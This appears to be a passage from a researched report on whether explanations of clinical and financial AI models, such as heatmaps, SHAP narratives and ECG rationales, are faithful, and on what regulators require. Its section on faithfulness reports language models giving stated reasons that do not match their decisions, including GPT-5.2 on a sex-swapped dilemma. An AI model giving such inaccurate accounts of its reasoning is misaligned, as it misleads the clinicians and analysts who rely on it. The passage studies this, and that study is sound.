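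The planted signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. The table shows the scores for integrated-gradients heatmaps on two collections of computer-drawn shapes. The "no clue" columns cover images without the signal, from a class that had never had it.

| Planted signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, no clue | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, no clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
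| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 99% | 98% |

Cardozo and colleagues note that the heatmaps in the last column show no obvious sign that a person could use, but they did not test this on people.

They also criticise the earlier similarity measures, with good reason. On an artificial task, they compared perfect heatmaps with heatmaps of noise. The measure for known signals was 1.00 for the perfect heatmaps and 0.97 for the noise, so it barely distinguished them. Their own score was 82% for the perfect heatmaps and 51% for the noise.

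The two papers are compatible, because a classifier can add up differences that are too small to see. Suppose that relying on a shortcut raises the average score of every cell in a heatmap by a tenth of its usual spread between models. A classifier that adds up $k$ independent cells can tell the two kinds of model apart with accuracy

$$\Phi\big(0.05\sqrt{k}\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. One cell gives 52% and ten cells give 56%, but 1,000 cells give 94%. A person looking at the picture would see nothing unusual in any part of it, and software that rescales the colours of each heatmap could remove the shift from the display altogether. Neighbouring cells in a real heatmap are correlated, which reduces the gain from adding them up, though a classifier can also learn more complicated patterns than a sum.

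The classifier also had labelled examples from 140 models, which no reviewer would have. Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested it on the same planted signal, so it learned what dependence on that particular stripe looks like. The signal was unknown only in that some of the images lacked it. The study shows that heatmaps contain information about shortcuts, but not that anyone could extract it without first naming the shortcut and training models that use it.

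A hospital with the training data could do this for a shortcut it suspects. But if it can add the suspected signal to recordings, calculating the spurious score takes much less work and directly tests whether the model relies on that signal.

### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

The first version of the Epic sepsis model, which American hospitals have used widely, is the best-documented case of a clinical time-series model relying on a shortcut. It reads the patient's electronic record every 20 minutes and gives a risk score from 0 to 100. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers had also defined the onset of sepsis as the time the clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model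 was therefore learning to predict what doctors would do.

A hypothetical patient shows why it is hard to see that a model relies on the wrong signal. The example uses a simple additive score with an alert threshold of 6, the same threshold Michigan's hospital used.

| Time | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | Heart rate slightly raised | 3 |
| 14:00 | Heart rate and temperature rising | 5 |
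| 14:20 | The doctor suspects sepsis, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics | |
| 14:40 | The software updates the score and sends an alert | 9 |
| 16:00 | The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis | |

An ordinary evaluation counts this alert as a success because it came 80 minutes before the patient met the criteria, even though it came 20 minutes too late to help the doctor.

Suppose the feature list at 14:40 reads "antibiotics +4, heart rate +2, temperature +1", on top of a starting value of 2. The list is faithful, because the antibiotics did raise the score by 4. It is also plausible, because patients on antibiotics often have infections. An expert could recognise the antibiotics as the doctor's own decision, but would have to ask what the alert adds to it. A heatmap would make this easier, because its time axis would show the colour starting at 14:20. But neither display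 would show whether the model was responding to a lactate result or to the test having been ordered.

Rerunning the model without the antibiotics gives a score of 5 and no alert, so this patient's alert depended on them. Finding out whether the model's alerts generally repeat what doctors already know requires a different test, on thousands of patients.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues ran that test on 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They needed neither an explanation nor access to the model's internals. They took the highest score from each stay and changed only the cut-off time. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

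| Scores included | Area under the ROC curve | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any of these orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the model does no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria, so the second row mostly includes scores that already reflected their suspicion. Of the four kinds of order, blood cultures mattered most. Counting only scores from before the culture order reduced the area to 0.53, while counting only those from before the fluid order reduced it to 0.61.

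The shortcut doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because an earlier cut-off also leaves less data. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its area under the curve also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Subtracting that 0.09 drop from the Epic model's 0.15 drop gives a rough estimate of about 0.06 for the part due to its use of clinicians' actions. Longer stays may also help explain a result below 0.5, because a patient who stays longer without an order has more chances to reach a high score.

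Before clinicians acted, the scores did not separate patients who later developed sepsis from the rest. This practical conclusion holds however one divides the drop.

Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage. Antibiotics have an obvious link to infection, so they are not strictly a spurious signal. A reviewer who looks only for inputs that make no medical sense will miss the leakage, because every input on the list makes sense.

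### Similar inputs, different result

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. Its inputs still include medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so an auditor reading the list of inputs would have much the same suspicion about it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, repeated the timing test on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. The area under the ROC curve was 0.82 to 0.92 when they used scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria. It was slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, when they used scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

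The suspicion was reasonable in both cases, but the test confirmed it only for the first version. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using that version as of August 2025.

The second version's result also has limits. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that requires a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, the ones an alert could help most. The figures also depend on taking each patient's highest score. At another hospital, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) got an area under the curve of 0.86 that way, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). The lower figure is closer to what a nurse would experience when checking the score at a random moment.

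### When the timing of a test is the signal

The mere fact that a test was done can be informative for tests other than lactate too. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical patients by the risk class that anaesthetists assign. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients in class 1.

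The hour of a test can also be a signal. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals usually draw blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round. A test at another hour may mean that someone was concerned, and the time of an order can predict death better than the result does. The review also describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed it to the body clock, but later work traced it at least partly to more frequent sampling of the sickest patients.

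Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only administrative data, such as demographics and first-day charges, without test results or vital signs. The models predicted death in hospital with an area under the ROC curve of 0.89, close to that of published models that used the full record.

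This shows how much a model *could* learn from clinicians' decisions, but not how much a particular model did learn. To find that out, an auditor can keep the times of a patient's tests, replace the results with typical values and rerun the model. If the predictions hardly change, the model relies mainly on when the tests were done. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports its main results alongside control analyses of how much measurement patterns contribute, and other developers could run similar analyses.

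Relying on the testing schedule can be useful when the aim is to predict how many beds a hospital will need, because the schedule reflects a doctor's worry. It becomes a problem when the model is meant to warn that same doctor, or when the hospital changes its testing routine.

### Device traces and financial records

The clearest documented case of a device shortcut is a hip-fracture model, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, that relied on the type of scanner used to take the images. Similar published cases are much harder to find for ECG machines, and for any of these shortcuts in bank models. People may rarely publish such audits, so the scarcity of cases is poor evidence that the problem is rare.

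If a specialist heart clinic uses one brand of ECG machine and a general practice another, a model could learn to recognise the machine from its filtering or background hum. Like the blur, this signal has no particular place on the trace. A bank's fraud model could learn from a field such as "card replaced" if staff fill it in after confirming the fraud and the training data doesn't record when they did so.

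| Suspected shortcut | What a reviewer might see | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment orders | A sensible item such as "antibiotics" | Count only scores from before the first order |
| Measurement frequency | The name of the test, as if its value mattered | Keep the times and replace the values |
| Recording device | Colour spread over the trace, or on an ordinary wave | Add one machine's filtering or noise to another's recordings and calculate the spurious score |
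| Data entered later | A strong and plausible predictor | Rebuild each record as it stood at the time of the prediction |

All four tests require someone to suspect the shortcut first. Domain experts are better placed to do this than the participants in the dog-breed study were, because they know how the data are recorded. A nurse knows that a lactate test at three in the morning means someone was worried about the patient. A fraud analyst knows which fields colleagues fill in after a case is closed. Asking these experts how each input gets into the record may uncover more shortcuts than asking them whether a heatmap looks right, though no study seems to have compared the two.

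Software may also be able to suggest candidate shortcuts. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extract the stretches of sound that best explain a classifier's decisions. Language models that accept audio describe each stretch, and another language model lists the concepts that recur. A person then judges whether, say, birdsong should count as evidence of a passing train. Pooling many cases reveals patterns that no single explanation would, and the auditor doesn't have to name them beforehand. For ECGs or payments, the method would need a model that can describe stretches of signal as reliably as these models describe sounds, and it would still miss any shortcut that the descriptions leave out.

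## What can be verified in a written explanation generated by a model?

Written explanations mix facts about the case with claims about the model. If an explanation says "flagged because the money left the account within hours", a fraud analyst can check the ledger to see when the money left, but not whether the timing caused the alert. A reader who has checked the facts may feel that they have verified the whole explanation.

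How much a reader can check depends on how the software produced the text.

| Text | What an expert can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores that a language model has put into prose | Values and dates, against the record; the direction and order of the reasons, against the table of scores | Whether the scores match what the model used |
| A rationale from the model that makes the prediction | Values and waveform findings; whether the reasoning leads to the stated answer | Whether the stated reason produced the answer |
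| A report or case narrative drafted for the file | Dates, amounts, quotations and cited rules | Why the draft includes these facts; what it omits, unless the reader goes through the whole record |

### Scores turned into prose

A language model that describes SHAP scores can misreport them, and software can count the errors because the correct scores are known. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) counts such errors in explanations written for people whom a random forest had turned down for credit, promotion or law school, or assigned to remedial classes. Five language models each received the person's data and the three features with the largest SHAP scores, and wrote an explanation addressed to that person. The table gives the results for 100 refused loan applications from a German dataset of the 1970s.

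| Language model | Values correct | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Another language model extracted the claims from each text for comparison with the scores. Van den Bulck and his co-authors checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

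The feature values, which a credit analyst could look up, were mostly right. The direction of a feature's effect was wrong much more often, and an analyst can't look that up in the applicant's file. In 86% of the direction errors across all four datasets, the explanation presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these plausible falsehoods. In the credit data, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, and so did a credit history labelled "critical". Both sound unfavourable, and GPT-4o mini never described them correctly.

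An expert can't catch this error by judging what sounds reasonable, because the false sentence is the one that does. The error also hides a possible problem with the model, which may have learned to treat a "critical" credit history as a good sign from a quirk in how the bank recorded its data. An analyst who read the true sentence might ask about this, but the false one gives them no reason to.

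Some written explanations are wrong because the scores don't include the reason for the decision. For a third of the students assigned to remedial classes, all three top features pointed towards passing. These students were assigned because the researchers had set the threshold so low that a 10% predicted chance of failing was enough. Two of the language models instead described the favourable features as risks. Students who had never failed a class were told, "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

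Automatic checking can remove many such errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tested this on 100 texts about credit, diabetes, stroke, school exams and football awards, each describing four features. About 30 had at least one mistake, although 96% of the directions and 99% of the values were right. Each text contains a dozen details, so even a low error rate per detail leaves mistakes in many texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the claims, a simple program compared them with the SHAP table, and Claude rewrote the texts that didn't match it. The number of texts with mistakes fell to six after one rewrite and three after two.

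The starting figure probably overstates the problem, because He and Martens chose the worst of four batches from an older model. The final figure may understate it, because it comes from the same checker that guided the rewriting. The checker also accepts vague wording, such as "many" absences instead of a number, as a correct value. When He and Martens added a step to make the prose flow better, the order of the features became less accurate in four of the five datasets.

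These checks compare the prose with the scores and assume that the scores are faithful to the model. Even when the two match perfectly, the reader learns no more about the model than from the ranked list of scores. The scores still need the removal and scrambling tests described earlier. All of these datasets also contain tabular data rather than time series. Displaying the scores beside the text would at least let a reader notice when the text reverses the direction of a feature's effect. A fixed template that copies the table would avoid this error altogether, though its sentences would be stiffer.

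### Five cardiologists and 84 rationales

Some models both make a prediction and write the reasons for it. *OpenTSLM* (2026) describes a family of language models that take the ECG signal directly as input. The model receives a recording, a line of background and a multiple-choice question, then writes a paragraph of reasoning followed by its answer.

Five cardiologists reviewed 84 of these rationales, two for each of 42 question types, and at least two cardiologists read each rationale. They answered three questions, each with a positive, a middle and a negative option.

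| Question | Positive ratings |
|---|---|
| Did the model identify the ECG features needed to answer? | 65.5% |
| Did it connect those features properly to the answer? | 62.5% |
| Did it take account of the patient's background and the recording conditions? | 85.1% |

The main result is that 92.9% of the interpretations were correct or partly correct. Including the partly correct ones makes a large difference, since more than a third of the ratings on reasoning were not positive. Some reviewers were consistently more generous than others on all three questions. Reviewers disagreed most often about the reasoning, usually by one step on the scale, and seldom gave opposite ratings.

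The high score for background is the least impressive because the model receives the background in words, including the patient's age and faults such as "baseline drift", so a rationale can do well by repeating them. The background may also be inaccurate. All four ECG examples printed in the paper list the same recording faults, extra beats and a pacemaker, for patients aged 37 to 66. In one example, "none" is the correct answer to the question of which kind of extra beat the ECG shows, although the background lists extra beats.

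The cardiologists were well equipped to answer the first two questions. They can see from the trace whether the P waves are regular, and they can judge whether regular P waves support the answer. But none of the three questions covers whether the model used the P waves. The rubric derives from standards for assessing doctors, where an examiner can ask the trainee a follow-up question or show them another ECG, whereas the cardiologists here had only one paragraph per recording.

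There is good reason to doubt that the paragraph always leads to the answer. The reviewed model answered only 46% of the full test set correctly. Its accuracy on the 84 cases may have differed, because they give rare question types more weight than the test set does. Still, a model that is wrong about half the time can evidently write reasons that cardiologists find at least partly sound.

In one printed example, from a smaller version of the model, the reasoning doesn't match the answer. The question is whether the duration of the P wave is above or within the normal range. The rationale concludes that it is within the normal range, but the answer that follows is "none", which the test counts as correct. The reasoning can't have produced that answer in the way it appears to. Any reader can quickly check for this kind of mismatch by comparing the last line of the reasoning with the answer,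 without knowing how the model works.

The training data help explain such mismatches. The researchers gave GPT-4o a picture of each ECG, the correct answer and a wrong alternative. They told it to write reasoning that led to the correct answer, to mention neither option before the end, and never to express uncertainty. OpenTSLM learned to imitate these texts, which justify an answer GPT-4o already had but are written as if it were still working it out. GPT-4o did poorly when it answered from the pictures alone, and the paper acknowledges that better-curated examples would probably produce better rationales.

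A clinician should not take a confident tone as a sign that the case is clear, because all the training texts were written in that tone. The paper calls the rationales a transparent window into the model's reasoning, but the expert review did not test that claim.

### Turning expert criteria into a score

Expert review is slow, so Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, tried to automate part of it. Instead of judging each explanation, experts agree once on a list of criteria for a task. A language model made the first draft of each list from the literature, and the experts left about 90% of the items unchanged. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, then scores any new explanation:

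1. It splits the explanation into single claims and merges repetitions.
2. It gives zero to claims that have no support in the input or do not help to explain the prediction. About 77% of claims pass.
3. For each criterion, it collects the related claims and labels the group as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0).
4. Each claim takes the best label of any group it belongs to, and the score is the average over all $n$ claims:

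$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i,\qquad a_i\in\{0,\ 0.5,\ 1\}$$

Suppose an explanation makes four claims about a patient at risk of cardiac arrest. The claim of a widening QRS complex is a complete match and scores 1. "Abnormal ST segments" and "a slow heart rate" are vague, so they are partial matches and score 0.5 each. "The patient looks distressed" has no support in the data and scores 0. The explanation's score is the average of the four, 0.5.

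The experts suggested grouping the claims. Doctors often need several findings together, such as two abnormal vital signs for one of the standard sepsis criteria, and a method that judged each sentence separately would miss these combinations.

In the cardiac task, the model receives two minutes of ECG as an image, along with the patient's age, sex, race and reason for admission, and predicts whether the heart will stop within five minutes. The table shows the results with the simplest prompt.

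| Model | Match with expert criteria | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.675 | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.539 | 61.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.529 | 67.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.522 | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.337 | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.315 | 40.8% |

Of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the explanations that sounded most like a cardiologist's, but it was wrong more often than right. A doctor who chose a model by reading the explanations would have picked it over Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right far more often. Across their seven tasks, which also include sepsis, surgery and astronomy, Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent link between how much a model's explanations sounded like an expert's and how accurate the model was.

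The cardiac labels may explain some of the mismatch. A case counts as positive if at least three of four vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure) left their set limits within two minutes, whether or not the patient had a cardiac arrest. A good reason to expect an arrest may therefore be of little use in predicting the label. But the labels can't explain the similar results on the other tasks.

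An explanation can also score well without using the ECG. Four of the ten cardiac criteria are advanced age, male sex, existing heart disease, and sepsis or shock, which the model can often take from the patient's background. The score is an average over the claims made, with no penalty for leaving out the ECG, so an explanation consisting only of "the patient is 78, male and has severe heart failure" could get full marks.

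Moderate evidence supports the accuracy of the automatic scores. Six doctoral students in machine learning, all co-authors of the paper and trained by the experts, checked 35 explanations. They judged the pipeline's steps 87 to 94% accurate, with half credit for partly correct output. They agreed only moderately on the filtering and the final labels (Cohen's κ of about 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The cardiac experts accepted most of the scores but found the evaluator's reasons sometimes incomplete or slightly inaccurate. The evaluator must also interpret medical information correctly, and the experts objected that it had treated a 30-year-old as being of "advanced age".

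T-FIX measures plausibility more systematically than a handful of ratings. A hospital could use it to find explanations that cite irrelevant or invented evidence. T-FIX does not show whether the cited features drove the prediction, and Havaldar and colleagues present it as an addition to faithfulness tests.

### Does the stated reason match the computation?

A stated reason can be tested because it implies what the model would do in other cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), predictors used a model's explanation of one decision to forecast its decision in an altered case. The explanations helped overall, but about 7% of those from frontier models and about 15% of those from two small models led every predictor to the wrong forecast.

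In one of the failures, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it stays on course and four women if it swerves. It chose to stay on course. Its explanation was that, with equal numbers, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle sounded sensible and fitted the first case, so nobody could have found the problem by reading that explanation more carefully.

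The evidence from finance is less favourable. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) examines language models that classify financial records and report whether each feature pushed the result up or down. For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, the reported directions agreed with its SHAP values 50.0% of the time, which is what guessing would give. Asking for a rationale raised agreement to 57.2%. The paper suggests that the models base these reports on the features' names. For example, a model might report that "savings" lowered the risk because savings sound reassuring, regardless of how the amount affected its output.

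SHAP is an imperfect standard for this comparison because, as the impossibility theorems showed, a positive score doesn't guarantee that raising the input would raise the output. A self-report could therefore contradict SHAP and still be right about how the model behaves. The 7% figure is more direct because it is based on the model's own decisions, but it comes from written scenarios and other text-based tasks. Neither result gives an error rate for an ECG rationale or a fraud alert.

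Editing the signal could help a hospital check whether a written explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model writes that an ECG is normal because the PR interval is normal. A developer can lengthen the interval in the recording, run the model again and compare the new answer and explanation with the originals.

| Answer | Text | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Reports the long interval | The stated reason holds up |
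| Changes | Still reports a normal interval | The model responded to something that its text misdescribes |
| Stays the same | Reports the long interval | The interval was not needed for the answer |
| Stays the same | Still reports a normal interval | The model may not be reading the interval at all |

The third row needs care because the model may have other evidence that is sufficient by itself, as with the ten abnormal heartbeats. The edit must also produce a realistic trace. Even so, we would learn more about the rationales from a few hundred such runs than from another round of ratings.

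### A drafted report, sentence by sentence

Language models can also draft documents for the file, such as an ECG report, a summary of a stay in intensive care or the narrative of a suspicious-activity report, which a bank sends to the authorities. The error rates above come from short texts about three or four features. A longer draft has more places for mistakes, and the model also has to choose what to include from the record.

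Take an invented draft about a bank customer:

> Between 3 and 7 March, twelve people paid a total of $4,800 into the account. The customer sent nearly all of it on within a day. Each onward payment was under $1,000, to stay below the bank's review limit. This pattern is typical of a money mule. The model raised the alert mainly because the money left so quickly. There is no sign of a legitimate purpose.

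| Sentence | Can the analyst check it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve people paid in $4,800 | Yes | Count and add up the entries in the ledger |
| Nearly all of it left within a day | Yes, once the draft gives a figure | Compare dates and amounts |
| Payments stayed under $1,000 to avoid the limit | Partly | The ledger shows the amounts and the bank's rulebook shows the limit; neither shows the customer's intention |
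| The pattern is typical of a money mule | Yes, as a general statement | Knowledge of past cases; it doesn't establish that this customer is one |
| The alert was due mainly to the speed | No | Someone must rerun the model with the same payments spread over several weeks |
| There is no sign of a legitimate purpose | Only by searching | Read everything in the record, including what the language model never received |

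The analyst should be most suspicious of the third sentence, because it joins two easily confirmed facts with a motive that nobody has established. Confirming the facts makes the motive seem confirmed too. In a medical report, "the heart rate rose because of the infection" has the same problem, since confirming the rise and the infection makes the causal link seem confirmed.

The last sentence shows why checking each statement separately isn't enough. Suppose the customer is the treasurer of a walking club, all twelve payments carried the reference "Lisbon trip", and the money went to a travel agent in instalments. The first two sentences would still be true, but the draft leaves out the references. An analyst who checks the ledger only for the figures in the draft could approve it.

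It is safer for the analyst to look through the account and note the important facts before reading the draft, although the draft then saves less time. The bank could do this for a random sample of cases and count how often the draft left out something important.

The fifth sentence is best removed unless the software can support it with a test, because a later investigator, or a language model summarising the case, may treat it as an established fact. To record why the model raised the alert, the bank can attach the scores, the reference input and the model's version to the file.

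## What have health regulators and hospitals asked of explanations?

Health regulators mostly ask for information that clinicians can understand and evidence that the software works. None of the American, European or British texts below sets a test of faithfulness, so an explanation could meet their requirements without matching what the model's output depended on.

| Rule or guidance | Position at the end of 2026 | Information clinicians can understand | Proof of performance |
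|---|---|---|---|
| US test for decision support outside device law | In force | Yes | A summary for users, with no FDA review before sale |
| US review of AI-enabled devices | In force | Recommended | Yes |
| US rule on certified health records | Duties on predictive tools ended on 28 December | No longer | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Reach medical devices in August 2028 | Yes | Yes, together with device law |
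| UK AI Airlock | Workshop findings, not policy | Recommended | Left to device law |

### Which decision support escapes American device law?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that counts as a device. In 2016, Congress took some decision support out of that category. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes readings from the body.
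2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

FDA explains how it reads these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version and was issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 version added conditions that were not in the statute. The new version is less strict about software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria,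 FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

FDA (2026) applies the first criterion just as strictly to signals. It treats an ECG waveform, and even a single QRS complex, as a pattern, so software that detects an arrhythmia from the trace fails the criterion. Repeated readings are also a pattern, although vital signs taken at separate visits generally are not. FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two and gives examples. Most of the cases in the table come from FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the slides for a public briefing in March.

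| What the software does | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects an arrhythmia from an ECG trace | Device | Analyses a pattern |
| Reads hourly heart rate and oxygen saturation, and alerts staff to deterioration | Device | Analyses a pattern; time-critical |
| Reads the patient's record and raises an alarm for sepsis | Device | Specific diagnosis; time-critical |
| Takes the ST shift from a written ECG report, adds blood results and flags a possible heart attack | Device | Specific diagnosis; time-critical |
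| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No enforcement of device rules | One appropriate output; no urgency |
| Does the same for the next 24 hours | Device | Time-critical |

Nearly all the ECG classifiers and ward alerts discussed so far would therefore be devices in the United States. A better explanation would not change this for an ECG model, because it fails the first criterion, which does not depend on the explanation. The fourth row shows that a developer also cannot avoid device status by using the written report instead of the trace.

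Urgency counts against software under the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. The concern is sensible, but time is only one obstacle. Even with plenty of time, a cardiologist couldn't tell the model $2x$ from the model $x^2+1$ by studying the explanation for one patient.

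### What counts as the basis of a recommendation?

For software that might qualify, FDA recommends giving the professional four kinds of information:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and its intended patients;
- the inputs it needs, why they are relevant and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
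- facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

The guidance is not binding, and developers may take another approach if it also enables independent review. It says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their approach works. It also warns against overloading the reader and suggests putting the most relevant information first, with supporting detail after it.

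The table includes software that predicts cardiovascular events in non-urgent situations. A doctor with all this information could confirm the patient's blood pressure, see that a blood test was missing, and judge whether the patients in the validation study resembled her own. These checks are useful, but she still couldn't tell whether the model uses blood pressure sensibly.

The FDA comes closest to asking for a faithful explanation when it says that professionals benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient. Its examples include matching the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline. Software that follows a guideline can show the rule it used, and the doctor can apply the same rule herself. A developer with a neural network would probably offer a ranked list of SHAP scores instead. The guidance includes no test, such as removing or scrambling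 inputs, to show that such a list reflects how the network used the data.

The fourth criterion therefore suits rule-based software much better than opaque models. Exempt software does not go through FDA review before sale, so the law relies on the professional's own judgement instead. With an opaque model, that judgement rests largely on a validation summary written by the developer. FDA limits the danger by still regulating software as a device if it is meant for urgent uses or analyses physiological signals.

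### What FDA asks of AI-enabled devices

Software regulated as a device does not have to pass the independent-review test, and FDA looks mainly at its performance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most were authorised through a route for moderate-risk products that requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technological characteristics and performance tests. An ECG classifier can pass this review without a heatmap, which is close to what Babic and colleagues recommended.

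In January 2025, FDA also published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices. It covers how to design information for users and how to test whether they can use it, and includes a sample model card, a short fact sheet about a model. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* summarises the guidance as a call for transparency about the model's architecture, validation in representative populations, early attention to bias and monitoring after release. In February 2026, the guidance was still in the lower-priority half of FDA's list of documents to finalise, though some law-firm accounts read as if it were settled.

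Tests with users can uncover faults in an explanation, but they can't show whether it marks the parts of the signal that influenced the model. For example, they could show that emergency doctors read a dark patch on an ECG as a sign of damaged muscle, when it is only meant to mark a stretch that influenced the model.

Devices that generate written explanations of their outputs have yet to go through this process. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI.

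### The fact sheets that certified records no longer need

A separate federal rule covered predictive tools inside electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and its 2024 rule, HTI-1, required developers of certified software to supply "source attributes" for such tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what these included:

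- who developed the tool and who paid for it;
- its output, its intended use and the uses it was not meant for;
- descriptions of the training and test data;
- whether it used particular demographic data or social determinants of health.

Users had to be able to reach a plain-language version on the screen or through a link. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty applied to any predictive tool a developer supplied as part of its certified product. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

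Source attributes gave hospitals a starting point for questions about a tool, but they did not explain individual predictions, and even a complete set would not have proved that the tool worked. A description of the first Epic sepsis model's training data, for example, might have led someone to ask how the developers had defined the onset of sepsis. Showing how much that definition mattered would still have required the timing test.

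ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. Its HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective from 28 December, removes all source-attribute duties and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The final rule drops only 14 of the 34 certification criteria ONC had proposed dropping, but it keeps the proposed cut to information about predictive tools.

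Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI when it proposed the cut. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. Both could be right about the facts, since a doctor on duty may never open a fact sheet, but the colleague who decides whether to buy or switch off the tool may need one. Clinical utility at the bedside is a poor measure of the fact sheet's value because its main readers would be buyers and auditors.

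National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers of predictive tools to check their customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law, which still apply. A hospital that wants the information HTI-1 required will now have to negotiate for it. It could use the same contract to ask for things not mentioned in HTI-1, such as the reference input behind a ranked list or permission to run the model on altered records.

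### What the EU's AI Act requires

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act apply to systems the law classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

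Article 13 requires providers to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose ECG model has no explanation feature could argue that it has nothing to describe, as long as doctors can interpret the output in some other way. If the product does draw a heatmap, the provider has to describe that capability, but Article 13 doesn't specify how to establish that the heatmap is faithful.

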